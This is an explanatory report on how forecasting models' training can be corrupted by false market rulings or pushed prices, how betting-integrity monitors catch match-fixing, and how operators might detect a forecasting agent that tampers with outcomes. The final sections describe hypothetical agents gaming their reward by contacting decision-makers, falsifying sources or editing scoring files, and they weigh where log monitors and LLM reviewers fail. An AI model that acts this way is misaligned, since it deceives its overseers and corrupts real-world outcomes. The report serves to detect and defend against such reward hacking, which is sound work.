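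The training papers and betting cases discussed so far contain no documented attack on a forecaster's training. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a false ruling looks like any other in the data and bettors may corrupt a model without meaning to. The closest case involves false evidence rather than false outcomes. Xu and colleagues report that tests on FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark, showed that agents were vulnerable to fabricated web pages. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also lists malicious attacks among the challenges for the field.

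### Market prices as training targets

A developer can avoid waiting for rulings by training a model to match market prices. If a contract trades at 30 cents, the target is 30%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) did this with the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. It measured the average logarithmic score a model would get if the market's probability were correct. Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from −1.66 to −0.42. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62.

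Levy had first tested how much a model can learn from single outcomes, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for getting close to the correct answer. Another replaced that answer with a random target, so an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. A third rewarded only the format of the answer. After 512 examples, the model was right about 75% of the time when trained on correct answers, 65% when trained on random targets and 67.5% when rewarded only for format. Training on random outcomes was therefore slightly worse than giving no information about the answer.

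This exaggerates the case against training on outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which can distort probabilities, and says this weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. The agents in ALPHABET and *Do Your Own Research* did improve by learning from outcomes. Levy also measured success against Polymarket's prices, so a model that had learned to copy errors in those prices would have scored well.

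Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias. An outcome is authoritative, but it arrives late and gives little information about which search or reasoning step helped. Prices give frequent feedback, but they may reflect thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes. Someone with money can also move a price without falsifying anything.

Whether outcomes or prices are more accurate depends on the number of similar questions. Suppose prices for one kind of event are all five percentage points too high, a squared error of 0.0025. The average of N outcomes has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the event's probability. Outcomes therefore become more accurate than prices after 84 questions for events with a 30% chance, and after eight for events with a 2% chance. Averaging over more questions reduces the error due to luck, but it doesn't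 reduce a bias that all the prices share or one caused by false rulings.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of a space launch. An early test succeeds with probability π, and the launch succeeds with probability β if the test succeeded and α if it failed. The right forecast before the test is (1 − π)α + πβ, but nobody can observe these three numbers. When similar events are rare, a market price is probably the best estimate of that forecast. When they are common, the outcomes are better, and a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market. A price taken after the test can sometimes be better than either, because it reflects the test result but not the luck of the launch.

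Training on both the market price and the outcome can limit the damage from a false ruling. Lee and colleagues describe a method from Halawi's group that counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. If a contract priced at 2% is falsely ruled a "yes", the method rewards forecasts only up to 17%, whereas the Brier score would give the highest reward to a forecast of 100%.

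### How long a pushed price lasts

Pushing prices is a weaker attack than falsifying rulings, but it can be much cheaper. If somebody raises a tenth of the prices in a training set by five points, the average target rises by half a point. One false "yes" shifts the average as much as 20 of these pushes. The effect depends on whether other traders undo the push before the developer records the price.

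*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In its model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and other traders are uncertain what the target is. The average target has no effect on the price, but greater uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy by making informed trading more profitable. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post summarizing the idea, says that manipulators, like other traders whose orders have nothing to do with a contract's true value, lose money to people who know more, which gives those people a reason to trade. The post assumes that almost anyone can take part in the market.

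The older evidence from election markets mostly supports this view. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied two apparent attacks on TradeSports, an online exchange, during the 2004 US presidential campaign. In September, an attack cut the price of a Bush victory by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes. On 15 October, large sales drove the price from 54 to 10 in a few minutes, but three minutes after the attack ended, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. Rhode and Strumpf also placed 11 rounds of random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, and prices typically recovered within hours.

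Newspapers made 19 accusations of deliberate price manipulation in New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944. Prices in presidential races generally returned to their earlier range within days. When Rhode and Strumpf included state and city races, prices after alleged Democratic manipulation were still above their earlier range five days later. The data can't show whether the accusations were true, but the difference suggests that smaller markets may recover more slowly.

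A larger and more recent experiment found effects that lasted much longer. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) used 817 questions on Manifold, where people bet with the site's own currency. They randomly chose some prices to raise by five points and others to lower by five, and left the rest alone. The ten-point gap between the raised and lowered prices was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. No push could cost more than the equivalent of $2 in charitable donations. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, the average push of four points cost $15.72, and its effect was still visible six days later.

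These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The TradeSports attack was enormous, sudden and in a market that many people were watching. The Manifold questions had an average of 27 traders when the researchers moved their prices, and a five-point change was small enough to look like a reaction to news. Traders would also have earned very little by correcting it. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders who find it worthwhile to respond, and a small market may not have any.

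*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale" with far more money. The whale always valued the contract ten points above the initial true probability. It needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause an error the researchers considered meaningful. When traders relied heavily on the current price to form their beliefs, errors could last longer or make the price swing back and forth.

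The 40% figure is not a general threshold. Smart and colleagues derive a formula in which the lasting price error equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its valuation. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation ten points too high would raise the price by four points, as would one with 10% of the money and a valuation 40 points too high. In the simulation, every ordinary trader receives a new, independent signal at each step, and these signals are accurate on average. Real traders often read the same news, so a real market may correct itself less well. On the other hand, the formula holds the whale's share of the money constant, while a real whale would tend to lose money to better-informed traders.

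Laboratory studies more closely resemble the situation of a model that learns from prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, outsiders forecast the value of an asset using only its market price. Prices improved the forecasts, even though the prices reflected only part of what traders knew. When the researchers gave some traders a stake in the forecasts, those traders tried to manipulate the price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand such attempts.

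For training, when a developer records the price may matter more than how long a large push lasts. A single reading at the bottom of the October fall would have put Bush's chance at 10%. A 44-point fall lasting five minutes would change a 24-hour average by only 0.15 points. But averaging would do little to reduce the effect of a small push that lasts for weeks.

### Cleaning the training data

Leaving out disputed questions removes little training data, since people challenge only about 1% of proposed outcomes, but it can introduce bias. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 2% chance, so about 20 happen. If bettors challenge half of the "yes" rulings and 1% of the "no" rulings, dropping every disputed question leaves about 10 "yes" and 970 "no", and the model would learn to report about 1% instead of 2%. An attacker could also remove a true outcome from the training data by challenging it, at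 the risk of losing a bond. It would be better for people to rule on the disputed questions again and drop only those with no clear answer.

This still misses a falsified source, because a ruling that correctly follows a false thermometer reading gives nobody grounds for a challenge. Comparing several sources is a better defence. If two sources are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one yes-or-no question in 10,000. The developer would discard the questions on which they disagree, about 2% of the total. But two websites that copy the same weather station do not have independent errors.

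Even without tampering, sources disagree most when an outcome is close to a threshold. Two airports near Paris may record highs of 21°C and 22°C on the same day. Discarding every such case would leave mostly easy questions and make the model look better than it is. A developer could instead discard a reading only if it differs from nearby readings by much more than usual.

Delaying the use of outcomes gives people time to find errors and doesn't require discarding any outcomes. It only works if the developer checks the source again, because an exchange may let a false ruling stand, as in the Myrnohrad case. Delay also slows learning. With 500 new questions a day, as in FutureWorld, a 30-day delay would keep up to 15,000 questions waiting, and the model would learn only from events at least a month old. Delay helps less with prices, since only a quarter of the average price push on Manifold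 had reversed after a week.

Lee and colleagues suggest giving less weight to prices from markets with few participants. Rasooly and Rozzi's results partly support this. Among the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 25% overall. Busy markets also cost more to move. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47% of the push disappeared, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker. A second estimate of the probability may therefore be as useful as more traders.

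Weighting by depth makes the model learn mostly about popular subjects, such as elections and sport, and less about obscure questions for which no good forecast exists. Traders can also fake volume by trading with themselves. But distrusting every price would waste useful information. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, people acting as managers made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they ignored useful information in the prices.

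A developer should not trust a market's ruling more because a lot of money is bet on it. More money makes the price harder to manipulate, but it also makes a false ruling more profitable. A question with $100 million in bets may therefore have an excellent price to train on and a ruling that needs extra checking.

Current training sets are small enough for such checks. Suppose a language model resolved Afifi and colleagues' 2,113 questions again and disagreed with the official answer on 17% of them, roughly the rate in Kota's tests on Kalshi questions. People would then have about 360 cases to review. They should also review a random sample of the cases where the model agrees with the official answer, since both may rely on the same falsified source.

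## How well betting monitors detect manipulation

Sports bodies and bookmakers have been looking for manipulated outcomes for much longer than prediction markets have, and several companies now specialize in this. Their experience, which covers only human players and bettors, shows that monitors can catch people who bet heavily or repeatedly on a fixed event. But betting data alone rarely proves a fix, and nobody knows how many fixes the monitors miss.

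### From an unusual price to a sanction

A monitor starts with a model of what the odds should be at each moment. Suppose soccer matches average 2.7 goals, or 0.03 a minute. If one goal has been scored after 70 minutes, a simple model gives a 12% chance of at least two more. If no one scores in the next ten minutes, the chance falls to about 4%. If the odds still imply 12%, people are paying three times what the bet seems to be worth, and the monitor raises an alert. Fixers often bet on a high number of goals. *Integrity in Action* (2026), the annual report of Sportradar, which sells sports data and monitoring, says such bets accounted for 26% of suspicious soccer matches in 2025.

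An unexpected price can have an innocent cause, such as an injured goalkeeper, a rumour or a mistake in the model. Analysts therefore compare the betting with the news and what happened on the field. At Sportradar, people review every alert before the company acts on it.

Odds show only that somebody is betting heavily. Account records can also show whether the bettors are new or have suddenly changed their habits. Sportradar tracks odds at more than 600 bookmakers and gets account data from hundreds of betting companies. In one soccer match, the main odds stayed stable, but several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks placed similar, unusually large bets on them within a short time. Analysts might have missed this without software that compared the accounts.

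The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), whose members are betting companies, also works from customers' accounts and reports suspicious betting to sports bodies and other authorities. Investigators can then interview players, and police can search phones and bank records. Many alerts never get that far. iGaming Capital's *Football and tennis dominate suspicious betting cases, MGA Q3 2025 report shows* says that the regulator in Malta, where many online bookmakers are licensed, shared 49 alerts that quarter. It sent sports bodies reports with betting data for 13 of them, was still working on nine, and decided the other 27 didn't need a report.

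### What the annual figures measure

Sportradar found 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, compared with 1,128 in 2024. It also reports that the rate fell from one match in 608 to one in 709. These rates imply that it counted about 686,000 matches in 2024 and 791,000 in 2025, so nearly all of the drop in the rate came from watching more matches. If fixers had little interest in the additional matches, the rate would have fallen even if fixing stayed the same.

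The number of suspicious matches reported also depends on how well the monitor detects them. Detected cases in cricket rose from 16 to 59 in a year, which Sportradar attributes partly to better software and partly to the growth of short-format competitions.

IBIA recorded 300 suspicious betting alerts in 2025, its highest total since 2020, according to Focus Gaming News' *IBIA report shows rise in suspicious betting alerts*. IBIA reported another 70 in the first quarter of 2026 (IBIA's *Q1 Integrity Report 2026*) and 76 in the second, of which 25 concerned soccer, 16 esports and 10 basketball. Its members monitor over 1.5 million events a year (IBIA's *Q2 Integrity Report 2026*), so there was about one alert for every 5,000 events in 2025.

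Sportradar's rate is about seven times as high. The two organizations cover different events, use different data and may set different thresholds, so both could be doing their job well. But neither rate is a good estimate of how many matches are fixed. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, makes a similar point about its own total, which rose from 501 reports to 587 in the year to March 2026. Its *Sports betting integrity reports and engagement* describes the number of reports as an indicator of both risk and vigilance.

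Confirmed cases are more informative but much rarer. IBIA's data helped to confirm that 54 matches were manipulated in 2025. This equals 18% of the year's alert count, but it isn't a reliable confirmation rate, because some of the 54 may have come from alerts in earlier years, and an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. Sportradar supported 125 sanctions in 2025. Dividing these by its 1,116 suspicious matches wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because one match can lead to sanctions against several people, often years later.

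### Why most alerts can be wrong

Fixed matches are rare, so even an accurate test produces many false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 matches are fixed, and that a monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

| | Matches | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 200 | 160 |
| Honest | 99,800 | 998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,158 |

Only 160 of the 1,158 alerts, about 14%, are correct. For at least half to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than 0.16% of honest matches.

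Human review can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers keep 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, they end up with 144 fixed matches and about 50 honest ones, so 74% of the remaining alerts are correct. But they also dismiss 16 fixed matches, on top of the 40 that the software missed. The review has to use new evidence, such as account records or video, because analysts who only look at the same odds again will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

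Sportradar's 1,116 matches amount to about 141 per 100,000, compared with 1,158 alerts in the example. Its published list is therefore much more selective than the first stage of the imaginary monitor, but outsiders can't tell what share of the listed matches were fixed. The 80% catch rate is also an assumption. To measure a real one, researchers would need a list of fixed matches compiled without the monitors' help, for example from confessions or police wiretaps.

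### Patterns in sumo and basketball

Economists have tried to detect manipulation from results alone. In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), Duggan and Levitt studied about 32,000 sumo bouts between 1989 and 2000. A top wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and his eighth win matters much more than the others because it gives him a winning record, which usually raises his rank. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has much more to gain from winning his last bout than an opponent who already has eight wins.

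Levitt and Dubner report in *Freakonomics* (2005) that wrestlers with seven wins and seven losses won 79.6% of their final bouts against opponents with eight wins and six losses, although their past results predicted 48.7%.

When the same two wrestlers next met without the pressure of the first bout, the earlier winner won only about 40% of the time. A deal to return the favour explains this reversal, whereas extra effort in the first bout does not. In 2011 Japanese police found text messages about fixed bouts on wrestlers' phones, and the sumo association cancelled its next tournament.

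Even a pattern this strong does not show which bouts were fixed. If fixing explains the whole excess, about 60% of these bouts were fixed, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.487 is roughly 0.796. Each win would then have about a 76% chance of being fixed. That would justify an investigation, but punishing every winner would punish many honest ones.

In *Point Shaving*, Wolfers (2006) looked for a different kind of corruption in 44,120 college basketball games. Bookmakers set a spread, the margin by which they expect the favourite to win. If the spread is 14 points, players on the favoured team can take a bribe to win by less than that, so that people who bet on the underdog win their bets even though the underdog loses the game.

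Wolfers reasoned that without corruption, a 14-point favourite should win by 1–13 points about as often as by 15–27. Strong favourites won by margins in the lower range more often than this. He estimated that about 6% of them were willing to shave points, which would affect about 1% of all games.

In *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, Bernhardt and Heston (2010) offered an innocent explanation for the lopsided pattern. A team that is far ahead wants to protect its win more than increase its margin, so it uses up time and rests its best players, and a 25-point lead can shrink to 12 without a bribe. They found the same pattern in games where point shaving was unlikely, which is strong evidence against using the pattern to count corrupt games.

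The sumo study is more convincing than the basketball one because the innocent explanation failed a further test in sumo but passed it in basketball. Some college players do shave points. Rybaltowski (2026) reports in *Two ex-college hoops players receive jail time for role in point shaving* that a court sentenced the first two student athletes in a large point-shaving case in November 2026. But such proven cases are compatible with a rate of point shaving far below 1%.

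### The Skënderbeu case

UEFA, the governing body of European soccer, has run a betting fraud detection system since 2009. Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020) explains that the system covers all UEFA matches and the top two divisions and cup competition in each member country. From 2010, the system flagged more than 50 matches involving Skënderbeu, an Albanian club. In June 2016, UEFA barred the club from its competitions for a season, and the club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Switzerland.

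The court asked whether it was "comfortably satisfied" that the club had been involved in match-fixing, a lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Football Legal explains that the standard is lower because sports bodies can't tap phones as the police can, so they very rarely have direct evidence of a fix.

UEFA's reports gave figures for how the betting differed from what the system expected, along with analysts' interpretation of how the betting related to what had happened in the match. The court accepted this combination and upheld the ban. Inside World Football's *CAS's Skenderbeu decision opens doors to prosecutors in war on match-fixing* quotes the ruling, in which the court called the system's output "valuable evidence that, particularly if corroborated with other evidence," could support a finding against a club.

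In 2018 UEFA imposed a much heavier penalty of a ten-year ban and a €1 million fine. Firstpost's *Court of Arbitration for Sport upholds Albanian club Skenderbeu's 10-year ban* reports that investigators suspected fixing in four European matches in 2015 and about 50 domestic ones since 2011, and received death threats during their work. The court upheld this penalty too in July 2019.

Switzerland's highest court then rejected the club's challenge in March 2020 because the club could not show that the arbitrators had violated its procedural rights. UEFA, which was a party to the case, says the judges confirmed that its detection system was credible and reliable, but no court measured how often the system is wrong.

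The number of alerts matters more here than any single alert. Suppose the club played 250 matches in the period and the system wrongly flags 1% of honest matches. If the club were honest, it would have two or three alerts, not 50. But this calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If bettors have heard that a club is corrupt, they may bet on rumours before many of its matches and cause a series of false alarms. Other evidence is therefore useful, and Football Legal's *The Skënderbeu case* recommends players' behaviour on the field and witness statements.

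Reliable evidence isn't always enough for a sanction to stand. In a separate case, the Albanian federation had also punished Skënderbeu, but CAS overturned those sanctions in April 2018 because the federation's rules gave it no proper legal basis for them. According to UEFA's *Decision of the CAS in the case KF Skënderbeu v Albanian FA*, the arbitrators stressed that they did not doubt the evidence.

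### Bets on a single pitch

One baseball pitcher can decide where a pitch goes, whereas fixing a soccer match usually takes several players. On 7 December 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Cleveland Guardians relief pitcher Emmanuel Clase of conspiring with gamblers. It found him guilty on all four charges he faced, three of which carry a maximum sentence of 20 years each. The jury also convicted his teammate and co-defendant, Luis Ortiz, of conspiring to launder money but acquitted Ortiz of three other conspiracy charges, according to News 12 Westchester's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026).

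The case focused on 20 pitches between 2023 and 2025, of which Clase threw 18 and Ortiz two. Prosecutors said Clase agreed in advance to throw a particular pitch slowly or outside the strike zone, the area a pitch must cross to count as a strike if the batter doesn't swing. People close to him passed the tips to gamblers, who won at least $460,000. His lawyers argued that messages about "roosters" and "chickens" were about cockfighting, not pitches.

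An alert about Ortiz led to the investigation. In June 2025, the betting monitor IC360 warned bookmakers about bets in Ohio, New York and New Jersey on two of his pitches, on 15 and 27 June. Both were the first pitch of an inning and went well outside the strike zone (Sports Illustrated's *Luis Ortiz gambling investigation sparked by two individual pitches*). *FanDuel Flags Ortiz Bets as Clase Trial Reveals Transfers* (K., 2026) reports that the bookmaker FanDuel had also flagged bets on Ortiz before his team put him on leave.

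By then, Clase's scheme had been running for about two years. Defector's *What's One Rigged Pitch* says it is hard to know why investigators caught him only after Ortiz had joined. A bookmaker may have had earlier suspicions that never became public. If none did, monitors missed nearly all of the pitches in the case at the time.

One bad pitch is almost no evidence of manipulation. Suppose 40% of a pitcher's first pitches miss the strike zone. Two chosen first pitches would both miss by chance 16% of the time, while 20 would all miss only about once in 90 million. But an analyst would need the betting records to know which 20 to examine among the thousands he had thrown.

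People on the field also did little to help detect the manipulation. Bo Naylor, who caught for both pitchers, testified that he didn't know people could bet on single pitches until the case began. He also said the pitcher has the final say on what to throw, and that even the best pitchers can't be sure where a pitch will go (ABC News' *Ex-Cleveland Guardians catcher Bo Naylor testifies he didn't know gamblers bet* (2026)). A deliberate miss therefore looks like an ordinary mistake, and because it rarely changes who wins, nobody has much reason to review it.

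The bettors could also combine a pitch with other events in a parlay, a bet that pays only if every part wins. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance, and a $1 parlay on both pays $4. A gambler who knows the first will happen wins half the time and gets back $2 on average. The parlay also looks more like an ordinary bet because it includes an event that isn't rigged.

Ortiz's verdict shows that an alert can correctly identify suspicious bets without establishing what the player knew or agreed to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged* alleged that Clase supplied $15,000 in cash for a bet on the 27 June pitch, and that gamblers won at least $60,000 on Ortiz's pitches. But Ortiz's lawyer told the jury that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed him communicating with a bettor.

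Scrutiny can deter fixers even when they aren't caught. In *Witness*, Purdum (2026) reports a gambler's testimony that his tips about Clase's pitches stopped because of the attention that followed another baseball betting scandal. But some of the pitches in the case came later, so the scheme had not ended.

After prosecutors announced the charges in November 2025, Major League Baseball said its betting partners would limit bets on single pitches to $200 and exclude them from parlays. The gamblers had won an average of $23,000 per pitch. At even odds, winning that much on one pitch would now take 115 maximum-size bets, which would be much harder to hide.

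Cricket has a similar weakness. Sportradar classes 91% of its suspicious cricket cases as spot-fixing, in which players fix a small event within a match, such as the number of runs scored in a few minutes. Spot-fixing often needs only one or two people.

### Who pays for monitoring

Sportradar has more than 330 partners, including leagues. More than 50 licensed betting companies in the United States and Brazil rely on it to meet their legal obligations. It does best commercially if clients believe both that fixing is a serious threat and that its service works. In its report, Sportradar attributes the fall in suspicious matches in Europe to tougher enforcement, and the rise in matches identified with AI, from 436 to 682, to better software. Both explanations may be right, but without an independent count of fixed matches, a monitor can present either a rise or a fall as a success.

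Bookmakers have a more direct reason to look for fixes, because they pay the winners. But the cheapest way to protect themselves may be to limit what a suspicious customer can bet, which pushes the fixer to another bookmaker without warning anybody. Malta's regulator concluded that a company can have few reports because it has tight betting limits, but it also found gaps in how companies monitor bets and pass on suspicions, according to *MGA Review* (2026). A low number of reports could therefore also result from poor monitoring or reporting.

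Bookmakers also profit from offering more kinds of bet, including ones that a single player can fix. Leagues share this interest because they have partnerships with betting companies. If a bookmaker stopped taking bets on single pitches, most of the customers it lost would be honest, while the damage from a scandal would fall partly on the sport.

Monitoring works only where monitors can see the bets. IBIA argues that governments should license many competing bookmakers, so that people bet on sites its members can watch. It points to Ontario, where licensed sites' share of online sports betting revenue rose from 5% in 2022 to 85% in 2023. More visible betting makes fixes easier to detect, though the policy also brings business to IBIA's members. A fixer can still bet on an unlicensed site. A large bet there may move the odds elsewhere and cause an alert, but a small bet on a minor event probably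 won't.

### Surveillance by prediction markets

An exchange such as Kalshi earns fees by matching traders. When someone wins a rigged bet, other traders lose the money, so the exchange has less to lose directly than a bookmaker does. It still has to worry about its reputation and its regulator.

Kalshi announced in February 2026 that it had opened about 200 investigations over the previous year, and published the results of two. An editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on contracts related to the channel. Kalshi's surveillance flagged him because he won almost every time on long shots. The other trader was a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on his own race and posted a video about it. Kalshi fined and suspended both.

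The editor's case involved inside information rather than tampering, and his run of winning long shots was easy to spot. The candidate made himself easy to catch, and his bet was tiny. These cases show that Kalshi enforces its rules at least sometimes, but neither the 200 investigations nor the 300 alerts measure how much manipulation occurs.

Polymarket announced in March 2026 that it would work with Palantir, a data analysis company, to build a monitoring system for its sports contracts. Outsiders can already search the public trading records of Polymarket's main exchange for manipulation, as Dai and colleagues did with the five-minute Bitcoin contracts, but those records don't name the traders. Licensed bookmakers know their customers' names but keep their betting records private, so outside researchers can't check how many fixes they miss.

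## Detecting tampering by a forecasting agent

An agent that tampers to raise its training score leaves no suspicious bets for a monitor to find. Unlike a bookmaker, however, the agent's operator (the company or person running it) can record everything the agent does, run it again from the same starting point, and choose which questions it gets. There are no known experiments on forecasters that can use tools to influence the events they forecast, so the case for each method below rests on calculation or on evidence from other tasks.

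### What replaces the suspicious bet

Suppose the crowd gives a bridge a 5% chance of opening by 30 June and an agent forecasts 90%. If the developer scores the agent by how much its Brier score improves on the crowd's, the agent gains 0.89 if the bridge opens and loses 0.81 if it doesn't. The agent gains on average only if the true chance of opening is above 47.5%. A confident forecast against the crowd is therefore the closest equivalent of a large bet on an unlikely event.

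Most forecasts like this will be innocent, because the agent's job is to find what the crowd has missed. It may have read in a local newspaper that the builders finished early. The forecast becomes suspicious if the log contains no such evidence and the agent writes to the engineer who has to approve the opening after making the forecast. The agent could also send the message before forecasting, since it would have good reason to be confident if it had already arranged the outcome.

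An agent trained on the plain Brier score, which mainly rewards making likely outcomes more certain, may tamper without ever disagreeing with the crowd's forecast. It could agree that a bridge has a 90% chance of opening and then act to make sure it opens, so only the action would be unusual.

### Tracing actions to the people who decide

Before the agent sees a question, its operator can list the people, records and accounts that will determine the answer. For the bridge, these are the engineer, the transport authority whose website announces openings, and whoever rules on the question. A program then searches the agent's log for messages, payments, posts or edits that reach anyone or anything on the list, and records whether each came before or after the forecast. Reading the authority's website would count only if the question were about how many people visit it.

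A match is a reason to read the message, but it doesn't prove tampering. Asking the engineer for the completion date is good research, but offering to pay for overtime would be manipulating the outcome. Some messages will remain ambiguous, like the first polite request to Fabian to correct his missile report.

The list is easiest to complete for the developer's own software, because the stored outcomes, recorded forecasts and scoring code are in known files. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes an earlier test of coding agents, *RewardHackingAgents*, that used file-access logs and a record of code changes to identify tampering with such files.

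Outside the developer's computers, tracing misses indirect routes. The agent might pay a freelancer to lobby the engineer, or post a rumour that a journalist repeats to her. Adding everyone who could influence the engineer would make the list very long and flag many innocent messages. The log may also have gaps, for example if the agent starts a program that sends an email after the recording ends. Kezendirane cites a METR test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, published in October 2026, which found that coverage can fail.

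### Comparing questions the agent can and cannot influence

An auditor should count how many long shots come true instead of relying on the agent's scores, because forecasting skill raises scores without making more long shots come true. The count has to include every long shot the operator assigned. If it covered only those the agent backed, skill alone would raise the total, since a good forecaster recognizes which long shots will come true.

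If 5% of such long shots normally come true and 12 of an agent's 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

Σ (from k = 12 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) ≈ 0.0043,

or about 0.4%. This is strong evidence against a single agent that the auditor chose in advance. But suppose the auditor tests 50 honest agents, each on its own 100 questions. The chance that at least one reaches 12 is 1 − (1 − 0.0043)^50, or about 19%.

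The usual correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate below 5%, each of the 50 tests must have an error rate of at most 0.1%, which raises the cut-off to 14. A second round with new questions works better. The last column below shows how often each rule would catch an agent that makes seven of its 100 long shots come true in each round.

| Rule for suspecting an agent | Chance of suspecting at least one of 50 honest agents | Chance of catching the tampering agent |
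|---|---|---|
| At least 12 of 100 come true | 19% | 50% |
| At least 14 of 100 come true | 2.3% | 18% |
| At least 12 of 100, then at least 10 of a new 100 | 0.6% | 42% |

The 50 agents need to forecast different events. If they all forecast the same events, they will get the same count, so the count can't be used to identify which agents tampered.

The test also depends on the 5% rate being right. If 7% of these long shots normally come true, the chance of seeing 12 or more rises from 0.4% to 4.7%. The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but one surprise, such as an unexpected election result, can settle several questions at once. The operator can check the normal rate by randomly withholding similar questions from the agent, but this takes many questions. If only 100 are withheld and five of them come true, compared with 12 of the agent's, chance alone would produce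 a lead at least that large for the agent's questions about 6% of the time.

For an agent trained on the plain Brier score, the auditor should check whether likely events happen even more often than expected. If 100 independent events each had a 90% chance of happening without tampering, at least 98 of them would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

Bettors tampering with the same events could also cause an excess. To check whether the agent is responsible, the operator can give it access to email on a random half of its questions and only web search on the other half. Bettors would affect both halves about equally, so a difference between them suggests the agent's messages had an effect.

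Reruns can then help with a single suspicious case. The operator restores the agent to the moment before it wrote to the engineer, connects it to a fake email system and runs it 50 times. In another 50 runs, the operator changes the forecasting question to one about a different bridge. If the agent writes to the engineer in 30 of the first set and two of the second, the original question probably prompted the message. However, the agent might notice that the email system is fake and behave better than it otherwise would.

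This method misses rare tampering. An agent that forces one long shot in 100 to happen raises the expected count only from 5 to about 6. The comparison also fails if the agent can influence the supposedly unreachable questions in a way the operator overlooked, because the count would then rise in both groups.

### Checking outcomes against a second source

Checking a second record of the event can expose a warmed thermometer or a false ruling. This works best if the agent doesn't know which record the auditor will use, since otherwise it could falsify both. A second record can't expose manipulation of the outcome itself, as happened on Coinbase's earnings call. If an agent gets a bridge opened to make its forecast correct, every honest source will report that the bridge opened.

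Sources can disagree without any tampering, and this can hide tampering when it does occur. In the five-minute contracts that Dai and colleagues studied, Bitcoin's price on Binance matched the official result only about 85% of the time. With a second source that unreliable, 1,000 questions would produce about 150 disagreements without tampering. These should help the agent's score about as often as they hurt it, whereas successful tampering helps. But if the agent falsified ten of the other readings, about 85 of the 160 disagreements would favour it, which is too close to the 80 expected by chance to distinguish from luck.

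With a second source that agrees 99% of the time, about 15 of 20 disagreements would favour the same agent. A result at least that lopsided happens by chance only about 2% of the time. It could still have an innocent explanation, because an honest agent learns the quirks of the official source. If the official weather station usually reads a degree higher than its neighbours, an agent that has learned this will tend to benefit when the stations disagree.

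### Having a model review the logs

Reading every log is too much work for people, so developers often give the job to another language model. That model has to distinguish tampering from honest failure, since either can make the score too high. Kezendirane built a small office task to test this. An AI agent had to check four orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence.

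A program labeled each run by replaying the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the simulator, undoing any suspected cheating and recalculating the score. In one illustration with six orders, an agent finishes three and removes the other three from its list. It scores 1.0, which falls to 0.5 when the removed orders are restored. Another agent honestly records all six orders but makes mistakes in three. It also scores 1.0, and its score stays the same because there is no cheating to undo.

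Of 60 runs by a small agent, 14 contained an attempt to cheat, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. Kezendirane gave two language models the same logs, along with a summary of what each action had changed, and compared them with a simple program that looked for the two known cheats:

| Monitor | Attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for the two known cheats | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
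| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Program with two rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the smaller model's instructions reduced missed cheats but increased false alarms, while the more capable model did better on the two errors combined. When Kezendirane compared attempts to cheat with honest failures that had inflated scores, Gemini rated the attempt as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The plausible range is wide, from 66% to 93%, because there were only 14 attempts.

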